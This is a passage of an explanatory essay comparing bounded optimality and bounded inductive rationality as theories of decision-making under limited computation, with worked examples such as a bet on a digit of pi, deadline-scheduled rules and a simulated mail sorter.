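# Designing a boundedly optimal agent or building one that learns to decide: two answers to limited computation

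## Why a limited agent cannot simply choose the best action

Bounded optimality and bounded inductive rationality are two theories of how an agent with limited computing power should make decisions. In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a chess program. Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and their collaborators developed the first theory within artificial intelligence research from the late 1980s on. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets out the second. Both start from a problem with the standard account of rational choice, under which an agent should take the best available action. Finding that action often takes more computation than any real agent has.

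### Expected utility and logical omniscience

The standard account is expected utility theory. Suppose that an action can lead to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and that a number u(x), the utility, measures how good each outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of the action is

p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ),

and a rational agent takes the action for which this sum is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20. If utility is simply money, the gamble is worth ½·(−10) + ½·20 = 5. Raise the chance of the loss to two thirds and it is worth nothing.

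A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however much time or computation it takes to find. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that such an agent calculates expected utility from its own beliefs, so it need not know how its actions will turn out, but it does need to choose instantly. Since choosing takes computation and computation takes time, they conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments.

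The usual axioms of probability also require an agent to give probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what it knows. This assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. People plainly don't know all these consequences. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, remarks that he can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that many people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591.

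Even keeping one's beliefs consistent is too much to ask. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, on which a person with 140 logically independent beliefs would have about 1.4 tredecillion cases to check, a number with 43 digits. A very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2^140, the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.)

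Some philosophers accept all this and keep the ideal anyway. Physicists begin with models that leave out friction, and a real reasoner might similarly try to come as close to the ideal one as she can. Someone who checks more of her beliefs for consistency then does better than someone who checks fewer. This defence seems reasonable for consistency, but it is less convincing for decisions in which an agent cannot get partway to the best action.

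### Running time

Running time is a measure of how hard a computation is. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step, and its running time is the number of steps it takes before it stops. This number usually grows with the size n of the problem, such as the number of digits in the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n^2 steps, as Aaronson explains, while factoring an n-digit number by trying every possible divisor takes about 2^n. For n = 100, multiplication takes about ten thousand steps and factoring about 10^30. At a billion steps a second, the multiplication would take a hundred-thousandth of a second and the factoring some 40 trillion years.

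Computer scientists write O(n^2), "of order n squared", for a running time that never exceeds some fixed multiple of n^2 once n is large enough. They leave the multiple unspecified because it depends on the machine. By convention, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n^2 or n^3, and inefficient if that time grows exponentially, like 2^n.

Order of growth describes how the number of steps increases as problems get larger, so it may not show whether an agent can solve the one problem it faces. Aaronson illustrates this with chess. Perfect play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board might take 10^60 steps, which is hopeless in practice but counts as efficient because the number is constant.

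### A bet on a distant digit of pi

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, described this difficulty in 1967. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

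Oesterheld and colleagues make this precise with a choice between two options. One pays the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain.

If the first option paid 1 when a fair coin landed heads, its expected utility would be 0.5, and the agent should take the sure 0.6. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so a logically omniscient agent assigns probability 1 to its true value. The first option's expected utility is therefore 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 if it is 0, and the agent should take the bet in the first case and the sure payment in the second. The theory's only advice is to compute the digit and then choose.

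No one can follow that advice. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, it seems to be unknown whether one can guess the n-th digit better than chance in less than order-n time. At one step per digit, a machine running at 10^18 steps a second would need 10^82 seconds to reach the 10^100-th digit, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Approximating the ideal does not help either, because stopping halfway through the computation does not give the agent partial knowledge of the digit. The agent must still assign the bet a value, and the axioms permit only the value that the full computation would have given.

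Most people would take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues agree with that choice, provided that nobody with the agent's computational limits can predict digits of pi better than chance. The digits would then be pseudorandom, meaning that a fixed rule determines every one of them but no efficient procedure can find a pattern in them. Cryptographers rely on programs that stretch a short random seed into a long pseudorandom string, although, as Aaronson notes, nobody has proved that such programs exist. Oesterheld and colleagues' definition of pseudorandomness requires that no efficient rule can pick out in advance an infinite series of places in the sequence where the average differs from the expected one, which is 1/2 for binary digits of pi.

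By this definition, pseudorandomness is a property of whole sequences, relative to a level of computing power. The 10^100-th digit by itself is just a 0 or a 1, so the argument for valuing the bet at 0.5 depends on treating it as one of many similar bets.

### Counting the cost of deliberation

An agent that takes as long as it needs to find the best action may choose it too late. Russell and Subramanian call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. They observe that a chess program of this kind will find the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

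Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, gave up the best choice as the standard. *From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) argues that prescribing a best solution is pointless if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. His example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Listing every tour would reveal the best one, but as cities are added, the number of tours soon becomes too large for any computer to list. Simon wanted a theory of procedures that find good solutions. He drew on studies of expert chess players, who seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move and who stop once they find a move good enough for their current aspirations. He called this satisficing. Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing usefully describes real decision makers,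 but they object that it never became a general method for prescribing what an agent should do. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed.

The statistician I. J. Good kept the maximising and changed what the agent maximises. He called perfect rationality "type I" and in 1971 set beside it a "type II" rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In the simplest version, the agent looks for the course of deliberation d that makes

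(expected utility of the action that d leads to) − (cost of d)

as large as possible.

To apply this to the bet on pi, suppose the agent regards 0 and 1 as equally likely. Without computing the digit, it takes the 0.6. If it computes the digit, it will collect 1 half of the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8. The computation is therefore worth at most 0.2, and since it uses resources worth far more than that, the agent should not do it. This avoids the waste that bothered Savage. But the calculation began with a probability of 1/2, which logical omniscience forbids, and accounting for the resources used doesn't supply that probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Good had a device for this problem too. The agent imagines an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds part of what he knows, so the agent is uncertain about the accomplice instead of about arithmetic.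 This makes the uncertainty legitimate, but the agent still needs a source for the 1/2.

The second trouble with type II rationality shows up in chess, Good's own application. A chess program looks ahead by expanding positions, which means generating the moves available in them. It scores the positions at which it stops and passes the scores back to the position on the board. Under a time limit it can expand only a few. As Russell and Subramanian interpret Good, a type II rational program carries out the sequence of expansions that yields the best move among all those that finish in time. That sequence is hard to find. With 30 positions open to expansion at each step and time for only ten expansions, there are about 6 × 10^14 sequences, and the program does not know what an expansion will reveal until it has made it. Good proposed a fairly simple and nearly practical rule for chess, but Russell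 and Subramanian judge it far from optimal.

Reasoning about which computations to carry out before acting, and when to stop, goes by the name of metareasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, measured how hard it can be. One of their examples is a robot that may dig at one of three sites:

| Site | Chance of metal | Utility if found | Time to test |
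|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold) | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| B (silver) | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| C (copper) | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging at all is worth 1. The tests at B and C are always right, and the test at A is right 14 times out of 15. With unlimited time, the robot could simply run all three tests and pick the best site. With 5 units of time, it must choose which tests to run. The best plan is to test B first, then A if there is silver and C if there is none, because once the robot has found silver, worth 3, finding copper would not change where it digs, whereas a positive test for gold would raise the value of digging at A to 10/3.

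The problem is manageable with three sites. With many options, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing even the first test is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Almost all specialists believe that no efficient method exists for such problems. The result holds even when each option allows at most one test and turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from deciding what to think about. But this is a worst-case result, and some cases are easier. For example, an agent can efficiently find the best way to divide its time among several problems if each extra minute on a problem helps less than the last.

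Lin (2015) reaches a seemingly milder conclusion in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. At each step, Lin's agent either keeps planning or acts on its current plan, like a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Making this choice optimally is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end. The two results are compatible because Lin's agent has a single planner, whose every step the analysis takes as known in advance, and decides only when to interrupt it. But optimal metareasoning still takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem outright, and the construction in Lin's proof may itself solve that problem, which defeats the purpose. The agent would also have to ration the time it spends on metareasoning, which starts a regress.

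Russell and Subramanian trace the difficulty to the habit of optimising one decision at a time. Suppose a chess program manages its search with a rule of thumb that takes little computation. On any given move, another sequence of expansions would probably have done better, so the only defence of the rule is how well it serves the program over all the positions it will meet.

### Two ways out

Russell and Subramanian therefore have the designer do the optimisation. An agent program is the code that runs on a given machine and turns what the agent perceives into actions, so the program's behaviour already includes the agent's thinking and the time it takes. Of the programs the machine can run, the designer installs the one with the highest expected utility in the environments the agent will face. The agent itself need not calculate any utilities. Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) gives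 the philosophical background, which is that one can assess an agent using the assessor's probabilities and utilities rather than the agent's own. In the bet on pi, a designer who treats the digit as a coin toss would install a program that takes the 0.6 at once, and the designer, rather than the agent, would then have to justify the probability of 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues let the agent make its own decisions but do not require it to choose well from the start. Their agent faces a long sequence of decisions and considers rules, called hypotheses, that each recommend an option and promise a reward. By testing these hypotheses, it learns to follow the efficient ones that deliver the rewards they promise. For example, if it repeatedly has to choose between a bet on a remote digit of pi and a sure payment that varies, it learns to take the payment when it exceeds 1/2 and to bet otherwise.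 It may not do this the first time, but no one has to tell it the threshold.

Discussing Russell's work, Oesterheld and colleagues describe bounded optimality as moving the decision problem "one level up", from the agent to the agent's design. They say that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design, whereas their own learning agents can be built from a general recipe but behave reasonably only in the limit. They add that the designer may run into paradoxes of the kind that arise when an option's payoff depends on a prediction of the choice.

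They also rule out the more ambitious hope of a theory that would specify how best to spend, say, ten hours on a particular computer on any problem. Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal programs, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example, but only for a simple class of machines. Their result is consistent with the claim about problems in general, but it means that the work required by the design approach varies a good deal with the machine and the task.

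## Choosing the program instead of the action

A chess programmer chooses a program, and the program determines the moves in games that nobody has played yet. The theory of bounded optimality therefore judges programs, by their expected utility over the task environments the agent may face. A task environment is an environment together with the utility function that scores the agent's results in it. By 1987, Horvitz was using the term "bounded optimality" to mean making the best use of reasoning resources given the problems one expects to meet. Russell and Subramanian defined it formally and found the best programs for some simple machines.

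### From behaviour to programs

Their definition starts with an agent function f, which gives the agent's action after every possible sequence of percepts. The agent receives one percept at each moment, such as a camera image or an opponent's move. The function describes all of the agent's outward behaviour, including the moments when the agent does nothing because it is still thinking. If a chess computer takes three minutes over a move, its agent function assigns a null action to every moment of those three minutes.

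An environment E begins in some state, and the agent's action together with the current state determines the next one. An agent function therefore generates a whole history of states. The utility function U scores this history, and the score is the value V(f, E). A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face gives each one a probability p(E) and takes the average. Writing **E** for the whole set of environments,

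V(f, **E**) = sum over all E in **E** of p(E)·V(f, E).

A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest value of all. Russell and Subramanian think this standard is flawed because it doesn't refer to the machine the agent runs on.

They define an architecture M as a device that runs a program one time step at a time. In each step M takes the program, its internal state and the newest percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action. L_M is the set of programs that M can run. Running a program l on M yields an agent function, Agent(l, M). The functions that M can produce in this way form the set

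Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M}.

A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible on M only if a program running on M returns that output on time. Optimal chess moves are computable, for example, but a program that searched until it found them would run out of time in a tournament game.

The value of a program is the value of the behaviour it produces, so V(l, M, **E**) = V(Agent(l, M), **E**). The bounded-optimal program is then

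l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L_M,

where "argmax" means the program that makes the value as large as possible. If several programs tie for the highest value, each of them qualifies.

Under this definition, thinking has no separate price. Slow thinking lowers a program's value only through what happens in the environment in the meantime. The best program depends on the machine, so a faster processor may call for a different one. (Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which disregards constant factors in speed or memory.)

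### Why a best program exists

No real agent can be perfectly rational, but on any finite machine some program is bounded optimal. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits. It can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but every one has some expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one must have the highest score, though Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot say which.

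In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says he adopted the definition because he wanted one that was certain to have a solution, since a field that sets out to build perfect utility maximisers "can't even maximize utility on a chessboard".

By the same argument, the best program for an agent that faces only one problem is, oddly, one with the right choice already written into it. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe an agent that wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number n is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. For one particular n, the best program simply prints either "prime" or "not prime" without computing anything, and the designer would need to know the answer already to know which program to install. The same is true of the bet on a remote digit of pi when programs are ranked by their actual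 payoff.

Halpern and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is to choose the program before learning n, so that it has to do well on many numbers. The other is to put the designer's ignorance into the probabilities by including states in which n counts as prime even if it isn't. Such states are mathematically impossible, but they represent the beliefs of someone who cannot do the arithmetic. The first remedy fits Russell and Subramanian's definition because their V is an average over the environments the agent may face. The definition takes the distribution over those environments as given, so it matters a great deal that the designer has a sensible one.

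### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Finding l_opt for chess is far too hard, so Russell and Subramanian turn to a much simpler machine. It has a set of decision procedures, or rules, and a program is a fixed list of rules to run in order. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for acting on its recommendation. When the deadline arrives, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has so far. If no rule has finished, it receives no reward.

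With a known deadline, the best program is a single rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. A single rule is also best if there is no deadline but every second of running time reduces the result's value by a fixed amount c. The designer then picks the rule for which quality minus c times running time is highest.

An unknown deadline makes the problem more interesting. Russell and Subramanian's example has three rules:

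- rule 1, with quality 0.2, takes 2 seconds;
- rule 2, with quality 0.5, takes 5 seconds;
- rule 3, with quality 0.7, takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and a signal announces it. Suppose the program runs rule 1 and then rule 2. Rule 1 finishes at 2 seconds and rule 2 at 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5, in which case the agent earns 0.2. It falls after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, in which case the agent earns 0.5. The value of the program is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of every other sequence worth considering:

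| Program | Rules finish at (seconds) | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1, 2 | 2, 7 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 9 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2, 3 | 5, 12 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 7, 14 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian correctly call the sequence of rules 1 and 2 bounded optimal, but rule 2 alone does equally well. Running rule 1 first earns the agent 0.2 instead of nothing if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds. It also delays rule 2, so the agent earns 0.2 instead of 0.5 if the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds. The expected gain (0.3 × 0.2) and the expected loss (0.2 × 0.3) are both 0.06.

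The tie occurs only because every rule in this example delivers exactly 0.1 of quality per second. With a uniform deadline and time for both rules to finish, running a quick rule before a slow one is better than running the slow one alone if the quick rule delivers more quality per second. If rule 1 had a quality of 0.3, running it before rule 2 would be worth 0.30, compared with 0.25 for rule 2 alone.

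The example also shows that the best program depends on the task environment. If the agent knew that the deadline would come at 8 seconds, it should run only rule 3. With the unknown deadline, rule 3 alone is worth less than rule 2 alone, even though the machine and the rules are the same.

### Building the best sequence

With three rules, a designer can try every possible list, because there are only 15 ways to list one or more of them in order without repetition. With 40 rules there are about 2 × 10^48 ways, so Russell and Subramanian need a better method.

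They first prove that some optimal sequence runs its rules in increasing order of quality. Suppose a sequence has a better rule immediately before a worse one. By the time the worse rule finishes, the agent already has a better recommendation, so the worse rule only delays the rules after it. The designer can delete it without lowering the quality of the agent's action at any moment of interruption. Repeating this step leaves a sequence in increasing order that is at least as good as the original. The designer now only has to decide which rules to include, which reduces the possibilities for 40 rules to 2^40, or about a trillion.

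A similar argument shows that adding a better rule at the end never lowers the value. If the deadline interrupts the new rule, the agent still has its earlier recommendation. In the table above, adding rule 3 after rule 2 therefore leaves the value at 0.25, even though rule 3 could never finish in time.

Dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones, does the rest. Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i finishing at time t. Let q_i and t_i be the quality and running time of rule i, and let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t. Then

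S(i, t) = max over k < i of [S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k)·(1 − P(t))],

where k is the rule that comes just before i, and k = 0 stands for no rule at all, with quality 0. The formula holds because finishing rule i raises the quality of the agent's action from q_k to q_i, and this matters only if the deadline has not yet arrived.

In the example, running rule 1 first gives S(1, 2) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Running rule 2 next raises the quality by 0.3 in the 30% of cases where the deadline has not arrived by 7 seconds, so S(2, 7) = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Starting with rule 2 gives S(2, 5) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Rule 3 adds nothing to either sequence, and the highest entry in its row is also 0.25.

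For n rules with a total running time of L, this takes on the order of n²L steps. If the 40 rules take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, L is 820 and the designer needs at most about 1.3 million comparisons instead of a trillion. Some deadline distributions require even fewer steps. If the chance that the deadline comes in the next second is the same however long the agent has waited, on the order of n² steps are enough.

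The resulting program is provably the best within a narrow class of programs, those that run the same rules in the same order whatever the input. Such a program cannot inspect a problem first and then choose a rule to suit it. The method also assumes that the designer knows the rules' quality and running times and the distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian study how a system might learn some of this from data. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a richer set of programs.

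### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian then applied the method to a simulation of an automated mail sorter. The machine scans the postcode on a letter, a neural network tries to read it, and the machine sends the letter to a bin. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the deadline for sorting each one is the arrival of the next. The machine earns 1 for choosing the correct bin and 0 for a wrong one. It can also reject a letter, which takes no time and is possible even if no network has finished.

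In the simulation, a network that runs for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). That comes to 59% after one second, 93% after three and 99.5% after six, so very long running times bring little. Russell and Subramanian took 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and compared four policies. The first ran the optimal sequence of networks. The other three each used a single network:

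- the best single network for the given rate of arrival;
- the network whose running time equalled the average gap between letters, which they treated as finishing in half of all cases;
- the network that would finish before the next letter in 90% of cases.

Earnings per second peaked at about six letters a minute for both the optimal sequence and the best single network. At that rate the sequence earned about 7% more, with no additional computing power. The two rules of thumb were less dependable than either. The 90% policy did badly when letters came every three seconds or faster but caught up with the best single network once the gap exceeded four seconds. The 50% policy matched the best single network when letters came every two seconds or faster but fell far behind it when the average gap was longer than five seconds.

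A single network is a sequence of one, so the optimal sequence had to do at least as well as the best single network. The simulation shows only how large the difference can be, and the 7% figure depends on the accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed. The comparison seems fair in another respect, because a real mail-sorting system that they cite used one neural network on a chip, and the simulation compared the sequence with the best possible single network.

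They also varied how irregularly the letters came, keeping the average gap at 20 seconds. The optimal sequence earned about the same throughout, and its lead over the best single network grew as arrivals became less regular. The sequence has a usable reading from a quick network if the next letter comes early, and a slower network has time to improve on that reading if the letter comes late.

### Automata with limited memory

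The mail sorter has limited time, but other agents may have limited memory instead. Halpern and colleagues review one such case, which the economist Andrea Wilson solved. Her agent is a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state in response to signals. The number of states limits what it can remember.

In Wilson's problem, the world is either good (G) or bad (B) and never changes. Each round, the agent receives one signal from a fixed list. Some signals are more common in G and others in B. Each round there is also a small chance that the signals stop and the agent must decide between G and B. An agent with unlimited memory would count how often it had received each signal. An automaton with N states cannot do this, because the counts keep growing.

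Wilson worked out the best N-state automaton when the signals are likely to continue for many rounds. It ignores all but two signals, the strongest evidence for G and the strongest evidence for B. Its states form a line numbered 0 to N − 1. The signal for G moves it left with some probability, and the signal for B moves it right. Once it reaches either end, it is very unlikely to leave.

The order of the evidence therefore affects this automaton's decision, though it would not affect that of an agent that counted the signals. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with two five-state automata in a world that is bad. The first starts in state 1 and the second in state 2. Early signals happen to favour G, so both move one place to the left. Later signals favour B. The second automaton moves to state 4 and decides for B, while the first remains stuck in state 0 and decides for G. (Halpern and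 colleagues reverse the two decisions, but by their own description state 0 favours G.) Psychologists call this pattern belief polarization when people show it, and here it results from making the best use of five states.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman studied a slightly different problem, in which the world occasionally switches between G and B and the agent chooses in every round between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always pays 0. The risky one gains in G, loses in B, and is the only way to receive a signal. They could not characterise the best N-state automaton for this problem, but they found a simple family of automata that approaches the best possible average payoff as N grows, provided that switches become rare enough. In one test, the risky action paid 1 or −1 and the world switched once in a thousand rounds on average. An agent who always knew the state of the world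 could expect 0.5 a round. A five-state automaton earned more than 0.4, and a two-state one more than 0.15.

### Good programs that take bad actions

The automaton stuck in state 0 has the best design for its size but still makes the wrong decision, even though anyone taking notes could have added up the evidence against it. Cases like this are the main objection to judging agents by their programs, because it seems strange to call an agent rational when it takes a foolish action, even if it runs the best program.

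In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) calls this the problem of rational irrationality. He gives the example of a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. This is often a sensible way to choose, but it may lead her to pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. She would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out.

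The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, saying that it can be rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. Simon avoided it by calling behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On his view, the traveller's booking is rational because her method was. Thorstad calls this "the way of indirection" and objects that it leaves too little room for criticism. He cites a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Thorstad points to mounting evidence that the fault does not lie in how people supervise their own thinking. If so, a theory that counts an answer as rational whenever the thinking behind it was rational might have to call "10 cents" a rational answer. Thorstad proposes to evaluate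 the deliberation and the act separately, so that a good method does not automatically excuse the act it leads to.

Unlike Simon, Russell holds that for a bounded system there is "no notion of rational action that makes sense", because there is no answer to what one should do when one cannot calculate what to do. One can only ask which configuration would do best on average over the decisions the system will face. This view escapes Thorstad's criticism, since Russell never calls the foolish action rational. One can also still say that the ball costs 5 cents or that another chess move would have won, because these are judgments about the action, whereas l_opt is defined by how well the program does.

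Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences, while rule utilitarianism judges general policies for acting. Russell and Subramanian draw this parallel, but they note that philosophers moved towards rules because individual and social rationality can conflict, not because good acts were hard to compute. A common objection to rule utilitarianism is that it makes no sense to follow a rule when one can see that breaking it would do more good.

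Bounded optimality has a good answer to the corresponding objection. If an agent can detect with little computation the cases in which its usual rule goes wrong, the best program will check for them, provided that the check fits in memory and doesn't take more time than it saves. The machine could not have avoided the remaining mistakes without doing worse elsewhere. In the hotel example, the traveller should look for reward schemes and cheaper rooms farther out if doing so is worthwhile over all her trips, and otherwise she should accept an occasional bad booking.

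Russell and Subramanian defend the choice of programs more briefly. They argue that programs generate both actions and computations, and that "it is over programs that designers have control". This seems decisive for an engineer, who gains nothing by demanding a sequence of actions that no program she can install would produce. It helps an agent that is already running and has to decide what to do now less, because that agent cannot go back and choose its program. If the agent is a person, no designer chose its program either.

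### Resource rationality

Cognitive scientists have nevertheless applied the idea to people, under the name of resource rationality. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose to understand human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. Icard distinguishes using the theory as a standard for assessing how people reason from using it to suggest hypotheses about how their minds work. Experiments can refute the hypotheses, but evidence that people reason badly does not refute the standard.

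Russell and Subramanian limit the agent by restricting the programs it can run. Resource-rational analysis, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it, instead puts a penalty for using cognitive resources into the agent's utility function. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, and each signal it reads is correct with a fixed probability above 1/2. A correct guess is worth 1, and reading each signal subtracts c. Suppose signals are correct 70% of the time and c is 0.03. Reading one signal and following it is worth 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67. Reading three and following the majority is worth 0.784 − 0.09 = 0.694, and reading five is worth only about 0.687. If the agent has to fix the number in advance, it should read three signals and ignore any later ones, which makes it appear to give too much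 weight to first impressions, as people often do.

Penalizing computation can have the same effect as limiting it. Halpern and colleagues observe that a suitable penalty for each state of an automaton can make an agent choose an automaton with exactly N states. The important distinction is between penalizing a single deliberation and penalizing a method used on many problems. Good's type II rationality compared deliberations for one decision, whereas an analysis that compares methods across many problems is close to bounded optimality. According to Russell and Subramanian, type II rationality and bounded optimality coincide when a designer builds an agent for one decision in one situation.

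Recent models specify the limits in more detail. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) treats a person learning a sequence as searching for a program that reproduces it, with separate limits on memory and computation. The memory limit makes her trade accuracy against program length, which is roughly −log p for a program with prior probability p, so more probable programs take less space to store. The computation limit restricts her search, so she may miss a good program even if it would fit in memory. *More Than Irrational* (2025) offers a general model of agents whose limited memory biases their beliefs. Earlier models mostly assumed other defects or dealt with particular tasks, such as searching a menu. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) extends the idea to language models, treating the additional computation they perform when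 answering as a form of adaptive resource rationality.

Some evidence suggests that the approach describes people correctly. Alvin Roth and two colleagues ran a contest for models that predict how people choose between a safe option and a risky one whose payoff changes. The most successful model combined occasional exploration, a tendency to repeat the last choice and reliance on a small sample of past results. Halpern and colleagues' automata behave in much the same way, and the researchers report that some of them reproduce what people did in these tasks. However, a simple machine that resembles people need not be the best one for their resources, and nobody knows what the best automaton for this problem is.

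A more general worry is that resource rationality explains too much. *The roots of rationality* raises one form of this worry, that without clear constraints, researchers could explain everything as optimal in some form. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, for example, if L_M contains only one program, that program is bounded optimal whatever it does. Russell remarks that one can present human mistakes as the products of a well-designed program "if you make enough assumptions". An engineer knows her machine's speed and memory before she looks for the best program, but a psychologist has to estimate the corresponding limits of the brain. If she estimates them from the mistakes she wants to explain, calling those mistakes optimal tells her very little.

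## Learning which rules to follow over many decisions

A designer choosing the best program for betting on digits of pi needs a probability for those digits before the first bet. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a learning agent that can start without one, which they call a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA). They give a criterion for what a BRIA must achieve over an infinite series of decisions, and prove by construction that a machine with limited computing power can meet it.

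### The setting

In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The next set of options may depend on the agent's earlier choices. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compares this to finding several boxes with different descriptions on the table every day. The agent takes one box and sees only what that box was worth.

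The theory assigns no reward to the boxes the agent doesn't take. Research on the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, instead assumes that every option has a reward in every round, whether or not the learner picks it. That research often measures a learner by its regret, which is the total that the best rule in a given set would have earned minus the total the learner earned. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this comparison because there may be no fact about what another choice would have earned, especially if the environment responds to a prediction of the agent's choice.

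The agent tries to maximise only the reward of the current round. In Oesterheld's example, a blue box gives a high reward now but lowers the rewards of the next 1,000 rounds. Under the theory, the agent should still take it. This excludes planning ahead, unless a whole plan counts as a single option.

### The two requirements

In each round, the agent chooses an option and states an estimate e_t of the reward it will receive. A hypothesis likewise consists of a recommended option and a promised reward h_t. The agent can consider any set of hypotheses, such as all 8-megabyte programs or all three-layer neural networks. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly use hypotheses that a computer can run in O(g(t)) time for some fixed function g, and they call these efficient. If g grows, a hypothesis may take more steps in later rounds.

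The criterion requires, to begin with, that the agent does not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit. The average overestimation after T rounds is

(1/T) × [(e_1 − r_1) + (e_2 − r_2) + … + (e_T − r_T)].

This average must eventually fall below any given positive margin and stay there. The requirement is weak by itself. Suppose an agent bets on a digit of pi in every round and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1. If half of the digits are 1, its estimates are right on average but useless in any particular round. Nothing so far prevents the agent from making terrible choices, either.

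The other requirement, coverage, concerns the hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. When h_t is greater than e_t, the hypothesis "outpromises" the agent, and the agent "rejects" it in that round. An agent may reject a hypothesis finitely many times without giving any reason. If it rejects one infinitely often, it must have evidence from tests. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends and compares the reward with the promise. The hypothesis's record after T rounds is

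sum over all tests up to round T of (r_t − h_t).

The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis only if this record, measured at the rounds of rejection, falls to minus infinity. A few bad results are therefore not enough. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for a fair coin toss paying 1 or 0 falls short by 0.4 per test on average. Its record will be near −40 after 100 tests and near −400 after 1,000, so the agent may keep rejecting it. If a hypothesis always delivers exactly what it promises, its record stays at 0 and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it.

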